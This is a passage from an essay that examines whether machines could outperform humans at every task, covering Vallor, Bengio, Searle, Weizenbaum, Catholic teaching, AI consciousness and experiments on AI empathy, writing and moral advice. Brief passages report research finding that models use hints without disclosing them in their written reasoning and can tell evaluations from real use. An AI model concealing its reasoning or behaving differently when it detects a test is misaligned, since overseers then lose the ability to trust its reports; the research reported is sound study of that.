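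A better argument for the third premise is that AI may soon do the research needed to overcome these difficulties. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, and the improved systems then do even more of it. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, which they call r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, because new ideas then get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

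Chan and colleagues admit that the data behind these estimates are limited, and that a shortage of computing power, slow training runs or a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay progress. The results on research taste suggest that exercising such taste might be one of those tasks. Faster software research would not speed up a drug trial or a robot's hands, though it might reduce the number of trials researchers need and the amount of practice the robot needs.

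The third premise also depends on what people choose to build. Somebody has to want a machine that is better than people at judging marrows at a village show, or at tuning a particular church organ. If each task needed its own specialised machine, many of those machines would never be worth building. A general system that learns new tasks easily would make machines much more likely to outperform people at such tasks, but governments or companies might decide not to build it, as Altman and Brockman have proposed for AI beyond a certain level.

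The case that machines could outperform people is therefore strong for any task whose result someone can judge. Lucas, Dreyfus and van Rooij did not identify any such task that people can do and machines never could, and the known limits of computation apply to people as well. If development continues, machines will likely outperform people at most work done on a screen. It is less certain that they will do so at physical work and at deciding what is worth researching. The argument can't be used to predict a date, since its premises would be true whether machines surpassed people at the last task in 2035 or in 2135. It also doesn't apply to activities without a result that anyone can judge, which may include a father spending time with his daughter.

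## The objection that some human capacities differ in kind

Many critics of AI think machines can't become better than people at everything, however much they improve. They have in mind cases like a father building a den out of sofa cushions with his daughter. They claim that people and machines differ in kind here, meaning that no amount of improvement on the same measure would remove the difference. A cheap thermometer and a laboratory thermometer differ only in degree, since a manufacturer could keep improving the cheap one until it was just as accurate. Both differ in kind from a person who feels cold, because greater accuracy would never make a thermometer feel anything.

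### Three versions of the objection

The morning with the cushions illustrates three claims that critics often treat as one. The first is that some activities have no standard of performance, so the word "better" does not apply to them. Somebody could score the den for height or stability, but a father who tried to raise the score would no longer be playing. Play can go badly, for instance if he spends the morning looking at his phone, but it doesn't follow that all the good mornings can be ranked. It would be odd to ask whether he or the father next door had played to a higher standard.

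Critics also claim that some capacities consist partly in experience, understanding or care, so a machine could match a person's behaviour without having the capacity. When a girl traps her finger, her father comforts her and fetches a plaster because he minds that she is hurt. A robot could say the same words in the same tone and fetch the same plaster, but on this view it would not be sympathising with her if it felt nothing.

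The remaining claim is that an act's value can depend on who does it. If the girl wants her father to come to her school play, a more attentive spectator is no substitute. Even the kindest neighbour couldn't replace him, so the claim doesn't depend on any defect in machines.

### Vallor's argument and her exchange with Bengio

Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, made the case in 2024 against calling AI "superhuman". Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

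1. A thing is superhuman only if it has the powers humans have and others besides, or has human powers to a greater degree.
2. Human powers include conscious self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence.
3. AI systems have none of these.
4. So an AI system that outperforms people at a great many tasks is still not superhuman.

Her examples mostly support the definition in the first line. A cheetah runs faster than any human, but nobody talks about "superhuman cheetahs". She thinks Superman counts as superhuman because he loves, grieves, hopes and doubts more deeply than ordinary people. In her view, flying and lifting heavy things don't make him superhuman, since a rocket can fly and a forklift can lift. She thinks today's AI is much more like a forklift than like Superman.

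The essay grew out of an exchange between Vallor and Yoshua Bengio at a machine learning conference in September 2023. This is Vallor's account, and Bengio may remember it differently. Vallor had criticised talk of superhuman AI in her keynote, and Bengio then used the term heavily in his own. She asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Before she had finished, he asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and then why a silicon machine could not perform any computation that a brain performs.

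Vallor doubts that computation fully explains how brains work, but she considers the idea respectable. She was shocked, however, that Bengio would not agree, at least at first, that human intelligence includes much more than AI tools can do. He returned to her question later in the session and seemed to want common ground, but she is still not sure what he believes.

Bengio's question was fair. If brains are machines, engineers might one day build a machine with every power a brain has. But Vallor was asking whether the systems of 2023 had those powers, so both could be right.

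By "superhuman", Bengio meant what he had written three months before the exchange in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which defined superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". He added that an AI could be a serious threat without being completely general or surpassing people at every task.

Bengio came closest to answering this objection in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024). He agreed that AI lacks "true" intelligence if that means being intelligent the way humans are, because it processes information differently. But he called this a distraction in a discussion of catastrophic risk, where what matters is what a system can do and what it is trying to achieve. He also wrote that consciousness is poorly understood and may not be necessary for AGI or superintelligence.

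### What "superhuman" means

Bengio defines "superhuman" by results, so Vallor's conclusion doesn't contradict his claims. He could replace the word with "better than people at a vast array of tasks" and keep all his warnings. Vallor writes that the warnings don't depend on the word, and she shares his worry about putting powerful, unreliable AI in charge of critical infrastructure.

Her definition also fits only part of ordinary usage. People have long called chess programs superhuman because they play chess better than any human, without implying that they grieve more deeply. Google DeepMind also uses the word this way in its levels of AGI. Vallor's complaint is stronger against people who never say which tasks they mean. When Musk predicts AI "smarter than any human", a listener can't tell whether he means a better problem-solver or something like Superman.

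Vallor also objects to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which counts only economically valuable work. She calls this a "bait-and-switch" that removes from intelligence everything nobody will pay for. She writes that the goal for decades was a machine equivalent to a human mind, and she quotes an IBM description of "strong AI" that includes a self-aware consciousness.

Definitions of AI based on performance are as old as the field, though some AI researchers did hope to build a conscious machine. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop on "artificial intelligence", defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. In 1965 Simon wrote about work and Good wrote about intellectual activities. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for a claim he wanted to refute.

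The point about unpaid activity is harder to dismiss, because anyone who shortens "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" to "outperforms humans" leaves out most of many people's lives. A retired man who sings in a choir and argues about politics with his neighbours may do nothing all week that an employer would pay for. Still, OpenAI was defining a kind of machine, and leaving play out of that definition does not imply that play is worthless or unintelligent.

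### Activities that are not tasks

Vallor asks whether anything a human being does is a task, and the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu answers that most of it is not. His *AGI is impossible* (The Hinternet, 2025) starts from a definition of AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Speaking Karakalpak, a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers in one province of Uzbekistan, is such a task. ChatGPT was bad at it in March 2025, and he expected AI to speak it competently by 2027. But people in a nearby village may have their own way of speaking, which nobody has named or written down, and speaking that way is just as much something humans can do.

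Some ways of speaking belong to a single family or couple. Smith-Ruiu imagines five-year-old twins who see cows from the car and start calling them "bows", because they like how their mother's face changes when they say it. He also imagines a lover who says "I'm cleepy" instead of "I'm sleepy". Translating this as "I'm sleepy, and I love you" would spoil it, since a touch could have conveyed the second half just as well. He suspects that most language works like this. One theory is that speech evolved from grooming, as a way to keep up social bonds without touching everybody. Contracts and meeting minutes came very late, and AI learns mainly from documents like these.

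In a follow-up essay in The Hinternet, Smith-Ruiu accepted that defenders of AGI usually mean a system that could *learn* any intellectual task, and that such a system could pick up the village's dialect as a visiting linguist would. He also admitted that he had dropped the word "intellectual" from his definition halfway through the first essay. But he still held that people do not want to perform intellectual tasks at all, and that they want instead to have theorems named after them or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong. He pointed to Aaryan Shukla, a boy who won a world competition for adding four-digit numbers at speed and was visibly nervous and joyful.

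This is a good account of why people do things, but the strong thesis is about how well they do them. A pocket calculator adds faster than Shukla, however much joy he takes in adding. The twins are a more difficult case. A machine might get a bigger laugh out of their mother, but they wanted to make her laugh themselves, and there is no result on which a machine could beat them at that.

Such activities can't refute the strong thesis if it covers only tasks. A counterexample would need a standard by which the twins do better than any machine, and Smith-Ruiu argues that none exists. Without such a standard, no machine can do better than the twins either. The thesis could therefore be true of every task while "AI will outperform humans at everything" was false, or at least meaningless for much of what people do.

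Limiting the thesis to tasks does make it easy for its defenders to cheat by claiming, whenever a machine fails at something, that it was never a task. They can avoid this by fixing the list of tasks in advance and including whatever people already judge one another on. For example, head teachers judge whether a lesson went well, so teaching a class belongs on the list even if machines turn out to be bad at it.

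Many activities have several standards and no agreed way to combine them. Vallor told Nautilus that she once tried to explain to a leader in AGI that justice has no mathematical solution, because people have conflicting values that don't fit on one scale. He replied that she must be bad at maths. Vallor was right, because a judge can't calculate how much deterrence mercy is worth. A machine could still outperform the judge without anyone having to combine the standards, if its judgment were better by every standard anyone had proposed. But if its sentences were more consistent than the judge's and less merciful, people with different values could reasonably disagree about which were better.

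### Searle's Chinese room

Searle gave the best-known argument that matching a person's output is not enough for understanding. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) he imagines sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rule book and passes back the shapes it prescribes. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he has no idea what the conversation is about. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape alone, so Searle concluded that running a program, even a perfect one, can't by itself produce understanding.

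Searle accepted that machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines. He believed that brains think because of their particular biology. A computer simulation of a brain, he argued, would no more understand Chinese than a simulated rainstorm would make anyone wet.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the room. No single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either, and Searle, the rules and the paper might understand it together. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. His critics reply that his brain might then contain a second mind that he had no access to. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that the story makes the program seem far too simple. A rule book that could keep up a conversation on any subject would be enormously complicated, and people have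 no reliable intuitions about what following it would involve.

The two sides in this dispute disagree about what understanding is. For a functionalist, understanding *grundsätzlich* consists of being able to explain it, apply it to a new context and notice when a colleague misuses it, so a machine that could do all of that would understand the word. Searle thinks the machine would still have no grasp of what the word means. Examining the machine's answers could not settle this, because he assumes that the answers are perfect.

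Searle's argument is therefore compatible with the strong thesis. His room answers as well as a native speaker, and he could just as easily have imagined a rule book that produced wiser answers than any speaker's. If he is right, a machine could outperform people at every task without understanding any of them. Its lack of understanding would not have harmed the company that signed the supply contract, provided the translation was correct.

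A critic might say instead that machines will perform worse because they lack understanding, for example that a machine without feelings will be bad at comforting people. If true, this would count against the strong thesis, but it is a prediction about performance that experiments can test. If people felt less comforted by the machine than by a person, engineers could try to improve it, and the gap might turn out to be a difference of degree.

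### Tasks that computers ought not to be given

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already made a different objection. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists suggested that similar programs could treat several hundred patients an hour.

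In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to be given some tasks, whether or not they can do them. McCarthy had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum replied that a computer might well reach correct decisions in a courtroom or a clinic, but only on a basis that no human being should accept. He thought judging people takes wisdom, which comes from living a human life among other people. He objected most strongly to using machines in work that depends on respect, understanding and love between people.

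This does not conflict with the strong thesis, because Weizenbaum allows that the machine's decisions could be right. If machines convicted fewer innocent people than human judges do, a country that took his advice would convict more innocent people than it had to. He could answer that defendants are owed a decision by someone who knows what prison would mean to them. That is a serious reason to keep human judges, but it does not show that they are more accurate.

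### Catholic teaching

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on human and artificial intelligence, is one of the most detailed statements of the objection. It acknowledges that AI often rivals or surpasses people in speed and skill when producing things such as text and images, but it objects to using "intelligence" in the same sense for people and AI. It holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, and grows through experiences such as an illness or a reconciliation. AI researchers, by contrast, count a system as intelligent if it gives appropriate responses, regardless of how it produces them.

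The Vatican concludes that AI can perform tasks but not think. It also holds that AI can imitate empathy in its replies but can't feel it, because emotions involve the body and a person's relation to their own life. In its view, humans are moral agents, who choose freely and accept the consequences, and machines are not.

The note says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which suggests a temporary limit, but also that AI's logical and mathematical framework imposes inherent limits. Part of the case for inherent limits is that AI has no body and works only with data. This is a weak reason to expect permanent limits, since engineers can give an AI a robot body with cameras and a sense of touch. The belief that human intelligence reflects the image of God, however, does not depend on what machines lack, and no test of a machine could refute it.

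The Vatican also warns that treating human and machine intelligence as equivalent encourages people to value one another for the work they can do. In its view, a person's dignity does not depend on any skill, and an unconscious patient has as much dignity as anyone else. If so, the strong thesis could be true without lowering anyone's worth. People who don't share the Church's theology can accept this too.

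Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on industrial workers' conditions. The date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI partly as a labour issue.

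Catholic writers also make weaker versions of the argument. Sammons (2026), in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, compares AI to the world's best basketball dribbler, who can't shoot, pass or defend. He grants that an AI refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to resolve for almost a century, but says that AI covers only a "thin slice" of intelligence. The comparison illustrates a jagged profile rather than a difference in kind, because coaches can measure shooting and passing, and a dribbler can practise both.

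### Evidence that could count against the objection

Some critics of AI treat every mistake as proof that a machine understands nothing, and every success as imitation. Scott Alexander's *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, satirizes this reasoning through a podcast debate about human intelligence between God and Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition. Iblis admits that humans can solve mathematical problems correctly but denies that they "truly understand" mathematics. As evidence, he presents a person who doesn't see that two things weighing a pound each weigh the same. He also asks a woman with a doctorate to draw a map of Europe from memory, and is unimpressed by the result. By his standard, no being that makes mistakes could count as intelligent.

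The satire works against people who infer a lack of understanding from errors. It doesn't affect Searle's argument, because his room makes no errors, or Vallor's claim that AI has no experience. But Vallor has also argued from errors. In late 2024 she told *Nautilus* that when a chatbot explains how it reached a conclusion, the explanation soon collapses into nonsense if the user presses it. She took this as a sign that the chatbot had never followed that line of thought. She also said that such machines only recirculate existing patterns with slight variations, and that developers were nowhere near AGI.

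These descriptions are now out of date. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have been recirculated, because nobody had proved it before, and the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture was also new. Claude had human help with its proof and built on an older method, as mathematicians do. Its reasoning did not collapse when computers checked it. "Nowhere near AGI" no longer holds either, since AI now meets some of the looser definitions, though not the strict ones.

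Vallor was partly right about explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The steps a model writes down can therefore differ from how it reached its answer. People also give mistaken accounts of why they decided something, so this alone does not show that a model can't reason.

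In her 2024 essay, Vallor wrote that AI systems haven't the slightest sense of their place and role in the world. Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested something close to this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The best models distinguished tests from real use far better than chance, though less reliably than people did. This ability is a practical sense of their situation, but it does not show that they experience anything. Vallor's essay also describes AI as a tool that answers questions and returns words or pixels. That is still literally true of a language model, but the words now include commands that run experiments and operate other software.

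Vallor's central claim is that an AI tool is "dark inside". No success at a task can refute this, because a machine that felt nothing might have found the same proof. But she told Nautilus that she has no objection in principle to the idea that people might build machine minds, and only denies that they are doing so now.

### Whether AI has experience

Vallor presents AI's lack of experience as a fact, and many scientists agree with her. Newswav's *Experts give warning about AI consciousness* quotes Karim Jerbi, a University of Montreal psychologist who co-wrote an article on the illusion of AI consciousness, as saying that current systems "do not feel anything" and that their fluency makes this easy to forget. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in his book *AI and Consciousness* that nobody knows whether AI is conscious, and that nobody will know until companies have made thousands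 or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute.

Asking a model whether it feels anything is not much help. It has learned from so many human descriptions of feelings that it could produce a convincing one whether or not it felt anything. Companies also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a denial is just as hard to interpret.

Researchers can examine a model's internal workings instead, but they need a theory of consciousness to know what to look for, and the leading theories disagree. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when its content becomes available to many specialised processes at once, and engineers could build a machine that works this way. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it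 ran. Other scientists think only a living body, which has to keep itself alive, can feel anything.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up a list of signs of consciousness from several scientific theories and checked AI systems against it. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which Searle would deny. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building a system with those signs.

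AI companies disagree about what to do in the meantime. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. It started a research programme on its models' welfare in April 2025. A few months later, it let some versions of Claude end persistently abusive conversations, a precaution that does little harm if Claude feels nothing.

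Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks that such precautions encourage a dangerous illusion. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he wrote that there is no evidence that today's AI is conscious. He warned against building "seemingly conscious AI", which would show the outward signs of consciousness, because people would campaign for its rights. Nautilus reports that he has also described AI's ultimate objective as putting what makes humans "so productive and capable" into software. He and Vallor agree that AI feels nothing, but he thinks this productive intelligence is what makes humans unique, while she thinks it leaves out most of what matters about them.

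Bengio does not claim that AI is conscious either. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* summarises an article he published in *Science* in 2025 with his student Eric Elmoznino. They argue that believing AI is conscious could make it harder to make AI safe. For example, a company might hesitate to shut down a dangerous system if its staff thought the system could suffer. They also argue that the belief might require institutional changes that society is unprepared for. Bengio and Elmoznino recommend making AI more like a tool and less like a conscious agent, at least for now.

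If developers follow this advice and succeed, Vallor may never have to call an AI superhuman, even one that does every task better than people. An AI would meet her definition if it had conscious self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence, and also surpassed people at most tasks. Nobody yet has a reliable test for whether an AI has these capacities.

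## Experiments on empathy, art and moral advice from AI

Researchers can test what people think of an AI's sympathetic replies, though not whether the AI feels sympathy. They have run similar experiments on writing and moral advice, which people also often call distinctively human. In a blind test, people judge human and AI work without knowing which is which, so their ratings depend only on the work. In a label test, people judge identical work after an experimenter tells some of them that a person produced it and others that an AI did. Any difference between the groups' ratings, called the label effect, must come from their beliefs about the author.

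Neither blind tests nor label tests can detect understanding or feeling. Searle's Chinese room would do as well as a native speaker in a blind test, and a label test measures only what people believe about the author, whether or not they are right.

### Empathy

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. Some believed another participant was writing it and others believed an AI was, but an AI wrote every reply. Across the nine studies, people who thought a human had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than people who thought an AI had.

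The effect was modest. In the first study, the two groups' average ratings differed by 0.34 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a random person who believed the author was human would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Replies averaged 9.15 out of 10 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label, so people still found the replies very empathic when they thought an AI had written them.

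Psychologists distinguish between understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about the person. Zhao found that the label clearly affected ratings of sharing and caring, but its effect on ratings of understanding was small and could be due to chance. Rubin and colleagues also found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing and care. Some of their participants would rather have waited days or weeks for a human reply than get one from a chatbot at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

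These studies can't show whether AI writes better replies than people do, because an AI wrote every reply they tested. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) varied the actual author and the stated author separately. It used 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with an answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 people read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The experimenters told some of them the truth about who had written the answer and misled the others.

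| Actual author | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's answers scored about a point higher than the physicians' under either label. The "physician" label added about 0.3 points, whoever had written the answer, so the wording mattered more than three times as much as the label. ChatGPT's answers scored highest when labeled as a physician's, but a clinic would have to deceive patients to present them that way. When both labels were true, ChatGPT's answers still scored higher than the physicians', 3.30 to 2.58.

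The physicians in this study were a weak comparison because they were answering strangers on a forum. Research assistants who did not know who had written the answers rated the physicians' answers as far more rushed than the AI's. The result is good evidence about hurried written answers, but much weaker evidence about a doctor who has half an hour with a patient.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and to pick a reply from one of two accurately labelled decks, "human" or "AI". In the first three studies, participants chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher.

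The size of the AI's lead seems to depend on who wrote the human replies. In the second study, undergraduate research assistants wrote them, and the AI led by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. For the third study, Wenger and colleagues took better human replies, some by trained crisis responders, from *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, and the lead fell to about 0.2 points. The situations and the AI replies also differed, so the better human writing may not explain the whole drop.

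### Poetry, fiction and other arts

The best-known experiments on poetry used ChatGPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the results came out. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, compared poems by writers such as Shakespeare, Dickinson and Plath with ChatGPT's imitations. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that in one experiment 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five imitations, and did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. In another, readers gave the AI poems higher ratings for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, though eWeek reports that they rated a poem lower when told that an AI wrote it.

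The readers were not experts. Porter and Machery suspected that the readers liked the AI poems because these were simpler, and that they mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) criticized the AI poems in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. His view doesn't necessarily contradict the readers', since a banal poem can be pleasant to read.

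The same problem came up in 2026, when *The New York Times* published a quiz with five pairs of short passages. According to SmarterX, 54% of more than 86,000 people preferred the AI's passages to those by published authors. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Max Read called the quiz a "deeply defective experiment" but did not doubt that most people would prefer AI writing. He thought this was because "people prefer bad art". If he is right, a popular vote is a poor measure of who writes better, and the judges should be people who know a lot about writing.

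In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, and three AI models to write up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The writers and 516 general readers then compared pairs of passages blind, and no writer judged their own work. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the writers strongly preferred the human passages, but general readers on the whole preferred the AI passages for quality.

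Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The writers now chose the AI's passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for closeness to the author's style. General readers chose it 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal among experts, who preferred human writing in 82.7% of comparisons before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. That study also used 28 writers and the same task, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

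Fine-tuning closed the gap in quality at a median cost of $81 per author. The gap was therefore one of degree, at least for passages of this length, though an expert reader could have taken it for a difference in kind before the fine-tuning.

But the task suited the fine-tuned model. It had trained on everything the author had published, while the human writers had to work in someone else's voice. The AI did not compete against Atwood herself or have to invent a style worth imitating. A good page is much easier to write than a good novel, and Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledged that the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent without human help.

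Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Many no longer trusted their own taste. Some began to say that the point of writing is the process and the intention more than the quality of the prose. They may have changed their criteria after losing to AI, or they may have always believed this and never needed to say it, because until recently people wrote all good prose.

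Label effects also occur in other arts. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, cite experiments in which people responded less favourably to paintings and abstract images labelled as computer-generated. Another experiment they cite found that listeners considered the same piece of music less moving or skilful if they believed a machine had composed it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which readers rated creative writing 6.2% lower on average, and considered it less authentic, if they thought AI was involved.

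### Moral advice

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. Scientific American quotes the team's conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

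The raters were members of the public recruited online, who may miss mistakes that a philosopher would notice. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch addressed both problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026). They gave GPT-4 only columns published after its release, and their judges included a panel of ethics scholars and clergy. In a blind comparison, the panel found the AI's advice more useful than Appiah's 55.5% of the time. Only 11 experts made this comparison, so experts in general could still clearly prefer either one.

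Meincke and colleagues then divided 642 members of the public into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and wanted advice from an AI 27% of the time. The second saw both pieces of advice with true labels and found the AI's more useful 47% of the time. The third saw both without labels and chose the AI's 54% of the time. The label effect is the seven-percentage-point difference between the second and third groups.

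The two groups answered different questions, so the rise from 27% to 47% doesn't show that people lose their distrust of AI once they see how good its advice is. The first group said whom they would *prefer* to hear from, while the second said which advice was more *useful*. Somebody could find a machine's advice more useful and still want to talk to a person.

People may also like advice because it is well written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this objection to an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, in which people preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues reduced the problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, but they could not fully separate the content of the advice from the quality of the writing.

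Researchers need a standard other than popularity to judge whether advice is good. *MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has kindly cooked. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about these dilemmas should include or avoid, and weighted them by importance. An AI model checks another model's reasoning against these criteria. The test does not seem to favour particular verdicts, because when experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas, both sides scored almost the same.

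The test's designers concluded that leading models' moral reasoning was still lacking, and that results in mathematics and programming did not predict it. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the test underrates the models. An answer can be good without mentioning everything on a philosopher's list, so Zhu and Lazar had the models write such lists themselves. Three leading models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while their ordinary answers covered 68% to 72%. The models also listed many relevant considerations the philosophers had left out. And 44% of the human criteria broke *MoReBench*'s rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these raised the models' scores by an average of 18 points.

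This shows that models can identify which considerations matter, but it is weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points with its lists but scored only 54% for its answers. Such a weak model listed considerations nearly as well as the best ones, so listing them must be the easy part. A model could mention both the friend's feelings and the value of honesty and still give bad advice about the meal. Zhu and Lazar also cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

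None of these studies checked whether people who took the advice were later glad they did. There is good evidence that people like AI's moral advice about as much as a professional ethicist's, but it is much less clear whether the advice is better.

### Two opposite conclusions

People who think that humans and machines differ only in degree can point to the blind tests, in which readers often prefer the machine's work. If machines lacked something essential to comforting people or writing well, as critics have long said, one would expect readers to notice. Most of these experiments used models that were at least a year old by the end of 2026, so they probably understate what AI can now do.

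This is a strong argument against the prediction that a machine without feelings would write unconvincing condolences, but it does not affect the claim that sympathy consists partly in feeling something. The blind tests also do not prove that machines outperform people in general at these tasks, because the human competitors were often undergraduates, hurried physicians or writers imitating someone else.

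The opposing side cites the label tests, in which the same words comfort people less when they are told an AI wrote them. On this view, people must want the words to come from a person as well as to be comforting, which supports the claim that an act's value can depend on who does it. The tests also give a rough measure of the advantage of simply being human, which forecasters in the AI Impacts surveys are told to ignore.

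That advantage looks small here, at about 0.3 points out of five for medical answers and seven percentage points for moral advice. But the human authors were strangers the participants would never meet, and the contact ended after one message. None of these studies compared an AI's reply with the same words from a sister or an old friend. The label would probably matter far more in such relationships, which are what many critics have in mind.

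### Whether the label effect is prejudice

A label effect shows that people care who wrote something, but this might be prejudice. They are prejudiced if they let the author's identity affect a judgement it is irrelevant to. For example, a teacher might give the same essay a lower mark because of the name at the top.

Haverals and Martin tested a judgement of this kind using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of them, and 556 people chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched each style. They chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped.

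How well a passage matches a style does not depend on who wrote it, so this swing of 13.7 percentage points looks like a bias. Part of it may be deference to a celebrated author rather than bias against AI, because the human label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but only with AI models as judges.

One exercise suggests that labels matter less when readers have something definite to check. Its style forbids the letter "e", but GPT-4 used it nine times. Readers were no more forgiving when they thought a human had broken the rule, though only about 30 people judged this exercise under each kind of label.

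The 13 AI models that judged the same passages had a much larger swing of 34.3 points. They would call a feature of the dialect authentic under a human label and exaggerated under an AI label. The models presumably have no desire for a human author, and they probably learned this pattern from human writing and from the human preferences used in their training. A label effect therefore does not by itself prove that people want a human author.

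Empathy is different because the author's identity is relevant. To someone judging how much a writer cared, it matters that the writer was a machine, which may not care at all. Similarly, a widow might think less of a condolence letter after learning that the sender's secretary wrote it, without being prejudiced against secretaries.

The label lowers some ratings more than others, whereas a general dislike of AI should lower them all by about the same amount. In Zhao's study, the effect was larger for sharing and caring than for understanding. In the study of medical answers, the "chatbot" label lowered ratings by about 0.3 points for empathy and 0.2 for quality of information. The lower quality ratings may reflect prejudice, or a reasonable guess that physicians make fewer medical errors. The extra drop in empathy ratings is what one would expect if people also wanted someone to care.

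In another sign of this, Rubin and colleagues found that people who believed a human had replied gave lower ratings if they suspected the human had used AI. They seem to have wanted the human to do the work. Zhao's smaller study found a difference in the same direction, but it could easily be chance. People are also poor judges of who has made an effort. Wenger and colleagues' participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones.

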